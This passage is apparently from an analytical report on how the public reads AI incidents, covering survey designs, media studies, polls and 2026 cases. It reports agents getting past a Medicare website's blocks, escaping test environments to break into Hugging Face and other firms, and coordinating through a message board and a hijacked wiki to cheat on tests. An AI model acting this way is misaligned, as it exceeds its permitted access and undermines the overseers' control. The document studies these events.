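Such an experiment could use the clinic story. Participants would first estimate, as a number, the chance of a serious incident in the coming year with the agent in the story, with the same developer's other products, and with other developers' products. Each would then read one of the three versions and make the same estimates again. The change in their estimates would measure signal value.

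The study should vary the developer's conduct separately from the cause. In half the stories, the developer would have tested the agent thoroughly, and in the rest it would have skipped the tests. That gives six groups, and a seventh would read about an ordinary day at the clinic. With 400 people in each group, or 2,800 in all, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. That difference is smaller than any of the gaps in expected failure in the studies of government algorithms.

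Participants should also rate on separate scales how much blame each party deserves, and say whether they support particular rules, such as compulsory testing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has questions that could help. One set asks people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. Another asks about the loss of human control, and specifies that "AI system" means the behaviour of the system alone, apart from the intentions of the people behind it.

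The pattern of answers would show how people interpret the misaligned act. If they take it as a sign that the technology is out of control, their estimates should rise for every developer's products, regardless of how carefully the developer in the story had tested its agent. If they take it as a sign that the firm was careless, their estimates should rise mainly for that firm, and mainly when it had skipped the tests.

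To detect the third reading, the researchers would need a final stage in which participants learn that the developer has repaired the agent, or that the man with the grudge is in prison, and then estimate again. People who see the agent as a hostile actor should doubt that a repair will hold, because they expect the agent to look for another way in. Their estimates should therefore stay high in the misaligned version but fall in the malfunction version. If estimates stay equally high in all three versions, people are probably responding to the image of the ruined clinic rather than its cause.

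## Polls and news: how the public read actual AI incidents

Large AI incidents were rare for a long time, so the public first came to see AI as a risk mainly because of warnings. Twitter users who connected AI with risk between 2007 and 2018 mostly had existential risk in mind, meaning the extinction of intelligent life from Earth. The idea became popular after experts began to speak about it publicly in the last quarter of 2014. That December, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end mankind.

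The warnings also had wider consequences, including new research institutes and a White House policy initiative. So something like social amplification happened without an accident to start it. But tweets are weak evidence of what people expect, because Twitter users don't represent the public and someone who repeats a warning may think it silly.

### News and readers' comments before 2026

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 articles on generative AI that 115 South Korean outlets published on Naver, the country's leading news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten of the most-liked comments on each article, 68,393 in all, and used a language model to group the articles and comments by topic. The largest topics in the articles were about business, such as cloud services, robots and the chip makers Samsung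 and SK Hynix. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, or betting that a share price will fall.

To see which risks came up, the researchers converted the texts and the definitions of 22 known AI risks into lists of numbers and measured how similar the texts were to the definitions. A score of 1 means the closest possible match and 0 means no relation.

| Rank | News articles | Comments |
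|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (.576) | Misuse (.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (.558) | Industry disruption (.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (.518) | Governance (.492) |
| 4 | Governance (.510) | Labour market (.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (.508) | Leakage of sensitive information (.482) |

Kim and Jung conclude that the media and the public perceive the risks differently, and that the media had only a limited influence on what readers discussed. The difference looks smaller in the scores, since misuse, industry disruption and governance appear in both the media and public lists. The top five scores for comments lie within .025 of each other, and only two reach .5, the level Kim and Jung treat as meaningful. "Misuse" here refers mainly to plagiarism and cheating, not to attacks. Its published definition includes a stray sentence about unequal access to technology, which may have affected the scores.

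More fundamentally, the method measures shared vocabulary, not worry. An article advertising protection against hackers could closely match the definition of cybersecurity. Articles also averaged only about 1.2 comments, so a small group of readers may have written most of them. The study is a useful record of what people talked about before the large incidents, but it cannot show how they would react to one.

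Where Americans get their news may affect what they suspect when an AI incident happens. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Regular readers of the right-leaning outlets might therefore be quicker to suspect a malicious actor, though the study did not survey readers. The study also left out much of the paid press, because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found.

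The AI risks people discuss most can differ from the ones they fear most. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. People wrote most often about controlling their own use of chatbots, but fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. Since people join these forums because they are already worried, the result may not hold for other people.

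### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study medical spending. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the website had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests until the agent found a way around the blocks (*Press conference*, 2026). The act was misaligned because nobody had asked the agent to break in.

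The direct harm was small. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with the test file.

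The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the government 29 days later by writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and Albanese announced the breach five days after that.

*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that, five days after the announcement, OpenAI apologized and promised to set up an Australian task force. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, pointed to gaps the breach had exposed in Australia's own defences. People thus described the same event in very different ways.

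| Who described it | Description | What it suggests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanese | The agent "didn't accept no for an answer", and humans must remain in control | A technology out of control | Prime Minister of Australia |
| Marles | The delay in reporting was unacceptable | A careless firm | Xinhua |
| News agency reporter | The agent "went rogue and hacked" a government website | A hostile actor | The Queenslander |
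| Reporter in New York | Was a foreign state behind it? | An attack by people | Prime Minister of Australia |
| OpenAI's email | The website had a "security vulnerability" | A weak government website | Information Age |

Most of these descriptions can be true together, but they call for different remedies, and the government pursued several at once. It began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, which makes sense if the websites were weak. It was also expected to make companies report rogue agents, which would help if the problem was a careless company. It wanted to bring criminal charges if possible, but had not yet worked out who was legally responsible.

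The breach deserves less credit for Australia's planned AI safety law, because Albanese had argued for guardrails in July and parliament had already set up a committee on AI. He called the breach "a clear illustration" of why the government was drawing up standards, and a reporter asked whether the timing helped his case. Like Fukushima in Germany, the breach strengthened a position that people already held. The taskforce that Albanese announced with the news is a clearer ripple effect, because its purpose was to review this incident.

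### Warning signs at OpenAI

The public first heard about a more dramatic incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *'Literally terrifying'*, a report by the Australian broadcaster SBS, described an agent that "broke free" and presented the case as a sign of the scale of the threat.

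Later details made OpenAI look more careless. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use an improvised message board and other agents go on the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents using the board to move through the network, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. These warnings resemble the earlier cases of relief valves sticking open before Three Mile Island. But it is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. If the staff had seen hundreds of similar alarms that came to nothing, letting the test continue would be weak evidence of how well the company was run.

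Some researchers were more concerned that agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, whose organization Palisade Research studies AI agents, compared this to learning that a pupil cheats in every class instead of just one. Bayes' rule shows why cheating on an ordinary test, though less harmful, can be the stronger signal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model will cheat at anything, and otherwise it cheats mainly when a task rewards hacking. If the first kind of model has a 90% chance of cheating on a security test and the second kind 70%, news of such cheating raises the 20% only to about 24%. If the chances on an ordinary test are 60% and 5%, news of cheating there raises the 20% to 75%.

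OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in their tests (Fortune, 2026), an incident the public might easily have missed. OpenAI regarded it as misalignment of a kind it had already disclosed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting cases that do not look like security incidents but "could provide insight into AI behavior and future risks". That is close to a description of signal value. Without a standard, companies were deciding for themselves which signals the public received.

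After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI slowed some of its training and tightened its controls, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026). The company cited both the breach and the rapid progress of its newest models as reasons.

### Break-ins during security tests

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported similar cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had got into the systems of three organizations during exercises meant to be against practice targets. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and the models were online.

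Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot, but also said that its models were not "perfectly aligned". The incidents could pass for accidents, since a model that believes it is in a simulation does not know that it is breaking into anything real. But in its September assessment, which covered four incidents, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The company also hired METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, with access to employees and transcripts.

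Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that is harder to blame on a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for tests, and the model took unauthorized actions online. OpenAI described two incidents with its own models at outside testers. One happened at the same institute, again with deliberate internet access. The other happened at the testing company Irregular, where a misconfiguration had let the models online.

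Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. Both headlines used the word "hacked", and The Indian Express called the Google case a "breakout". These words suggest an attacker or a prisoner rather than a faulty test.

Incidents at four developers are stronger evidence about the technology than four incidents at one developer, because a single badly run company cannot explain them. They suggest a shared cause, which could be how the companies train their agents or how they test them. In many of these cases, the models were working on hacking tasks without the safeguards of the public versions, so the evidence does not show that ordinary chatbots are about to break into computers.

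### Old incidents as fresh news

People also learned of the incidents in a misleading order. The Medicare breach happened in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but Australians did not hear about it until late September. By then OpenAI had announced tighter controls. A reader who took the Medicare breach for a new failure would have concluded that the controls did not work, although the breach predated them.

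Several of the incidents were found only because companies went back through their records, so a cluster of disclosures does not necessarily mean that agents were behaving worse. TechSpot reports that Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. News readers tend to remember the three incidents but not the number of runs, although estimating the rate requires both.

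The low rate is only partly reassuring. A model can break into an outside system only if it has a connection, and many of the 141,006 runs may not have had one. The rate would then be higher among the runs that did. The searches also showed that agents had been breaking into outside systems for some time without anyone noticing, which gives people a reason to raise their estimate of the risk even if the behaviour was not becoming more common.

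In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's powers over such models come from the EU's AI Act, which predates the incidents. As in Australia, the incidents gave officials a reason to use or extend plans they already had.

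### A freeway ban without injuries

According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after an incident that the company says caused no collisions or injuries. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

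Injury counts do not explain the ban. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and an event without injuries does not worsen that figure. But the event shows that the cars can fail to recognize a closed road or to wait for the police, which matters a great deal at freeway speeds. Several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a fault in their shared software, so other cars could repeat the mistake.

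The ban applied only to freeways, and a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets. A ban this narrow looks more like a specific inference from the event than general alarm about driverless cars. It also contrasts with the driving experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which people took less notice of near misses than of crashes. But the ban is evidence of how a regulator reacted, like much of the response to Three Mile Island, and the public may have drawn a different conclusion or none.

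### What the polls measured

Measuring whether the incidents changed people's expectations requires a poll question about expectations and an earlier result to compare it with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) brings together several surveys from 2025 that can serve as a baseline. The wording in the table follows the paper's summaries, not the original questionnaires.

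| Survey | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, June 2025, about 2,000 people in each of five countries | Concerned about AI's effect on relationships | 60% |
| The same | Concerned about AI's effect on jobs | 57% |
| The same | Think AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind | 42% (33% think they do) |
| The same | Confident that AI will benefit humanity | 31% |
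| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025, Americans | Worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos | 77% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025, Americans | Concerned that AI will permanently put too many people out of work | 71% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025, more than 5,200 American workers | Believe AI will mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run | 32% |

Most of these answers express general worry, and none shows whether people expected an AI agent to break into a computer network or thought its developer could stop it. Worry is a poor measure of such expectations. In various polls up to 2025, a steady share of around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet other surveys found that the public considered catastrophic outcomes unlikely. When people named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

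The figure on trust in developers is the closest measure of what people believe about management, and that belief affects how much an incident should change their forecasts. In the earlier example of good and bad managers, someone who initially sees a 5% chance that the managers are bad should expect accidents about 5.5 times as often after the first one as before it. Someone who starts at 50% should expect them only about 1.8 times as often, because they already expected trouble. If much of the public distrusted AI companies before 2026, a small shift in the polls would not prove that people ignored the incidents.

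A large shift would also be hard to interpret, because fear of losing jobs, objections to data centres, expert warnings and reports of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could all have increased concern over the same period. If 60% of people are concerned, sampling error alone can make two polls of 1,000 people each differ by four percentage points.

The announcement of the Medicare breach would have allowed a better test. A polling company could have asked Australians, just before and just after 24 September, how likely an AI agent was to break into a government website within the next year and whether developers could prevent it. Fears about jobs or data centres would hardly have changed in a few days. Asking the same questions in Canada, where the breach mattered less, would have helped to separate its effect from that of other AI news.

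### Concrete harms and extinction warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues use the surveys to argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of human extinction. They give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each participant answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though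 it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is reasonable evidence that Americans found the extinction messages less compelling than the others, but weaker evidence about what would mobilize them. The method forces people to choose, so some message has to rank first even if none would persuade anyone to sign a petition. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on jobs to create demand for regulation. The researchers also work in advocacy and wanted an answer that campaigners could use.

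Their data on internet searches come closer to testing signal value because they show how people responded to a real event. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine and the lawsuit that followed. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout. A single case cannot establish a rule, and people may search for regulation out of curiosity. But the contrast suggests that a concrete death can prompt people to look for a remedy even after abstract warnings have failed to.

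This is compatible with the record from Twitter. Experts' warnings may have determined which danger people associated with AI without giving them a reason to act on it.

The message test also doesn't show whether extinction did badly because of the subject or because nobody could point to an example. A case discussed by Trippenbach and colleagues favours the second explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, which they attribute to people's knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. Similarly, the incidents of 2026 could make warnings about a loss of control easier to take seriously. The Engagious focus groups, in which a real misaligned act persuaded some conservatives whom warnings had not, also support this. But a break-in at a statistics website is unlikely to affect a parent the way the death of a child does.

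Researchers could repeat the test with two versions of each message, one that cites a real incident and one that does not. If citing an incident helps messages about a loss of control much more than it helps messages about jobs, the lack of an example probably made the loss-of-control messages less effective in the original test.

Regulation may not depend on a mobilized public, because the officials responsible for a system can recognize a warning before the public does. Albanese announced a taskforce along with the news of the breach, before Australians could demand one, and California banned Waymo's cars from freeways although no one had been hurt.
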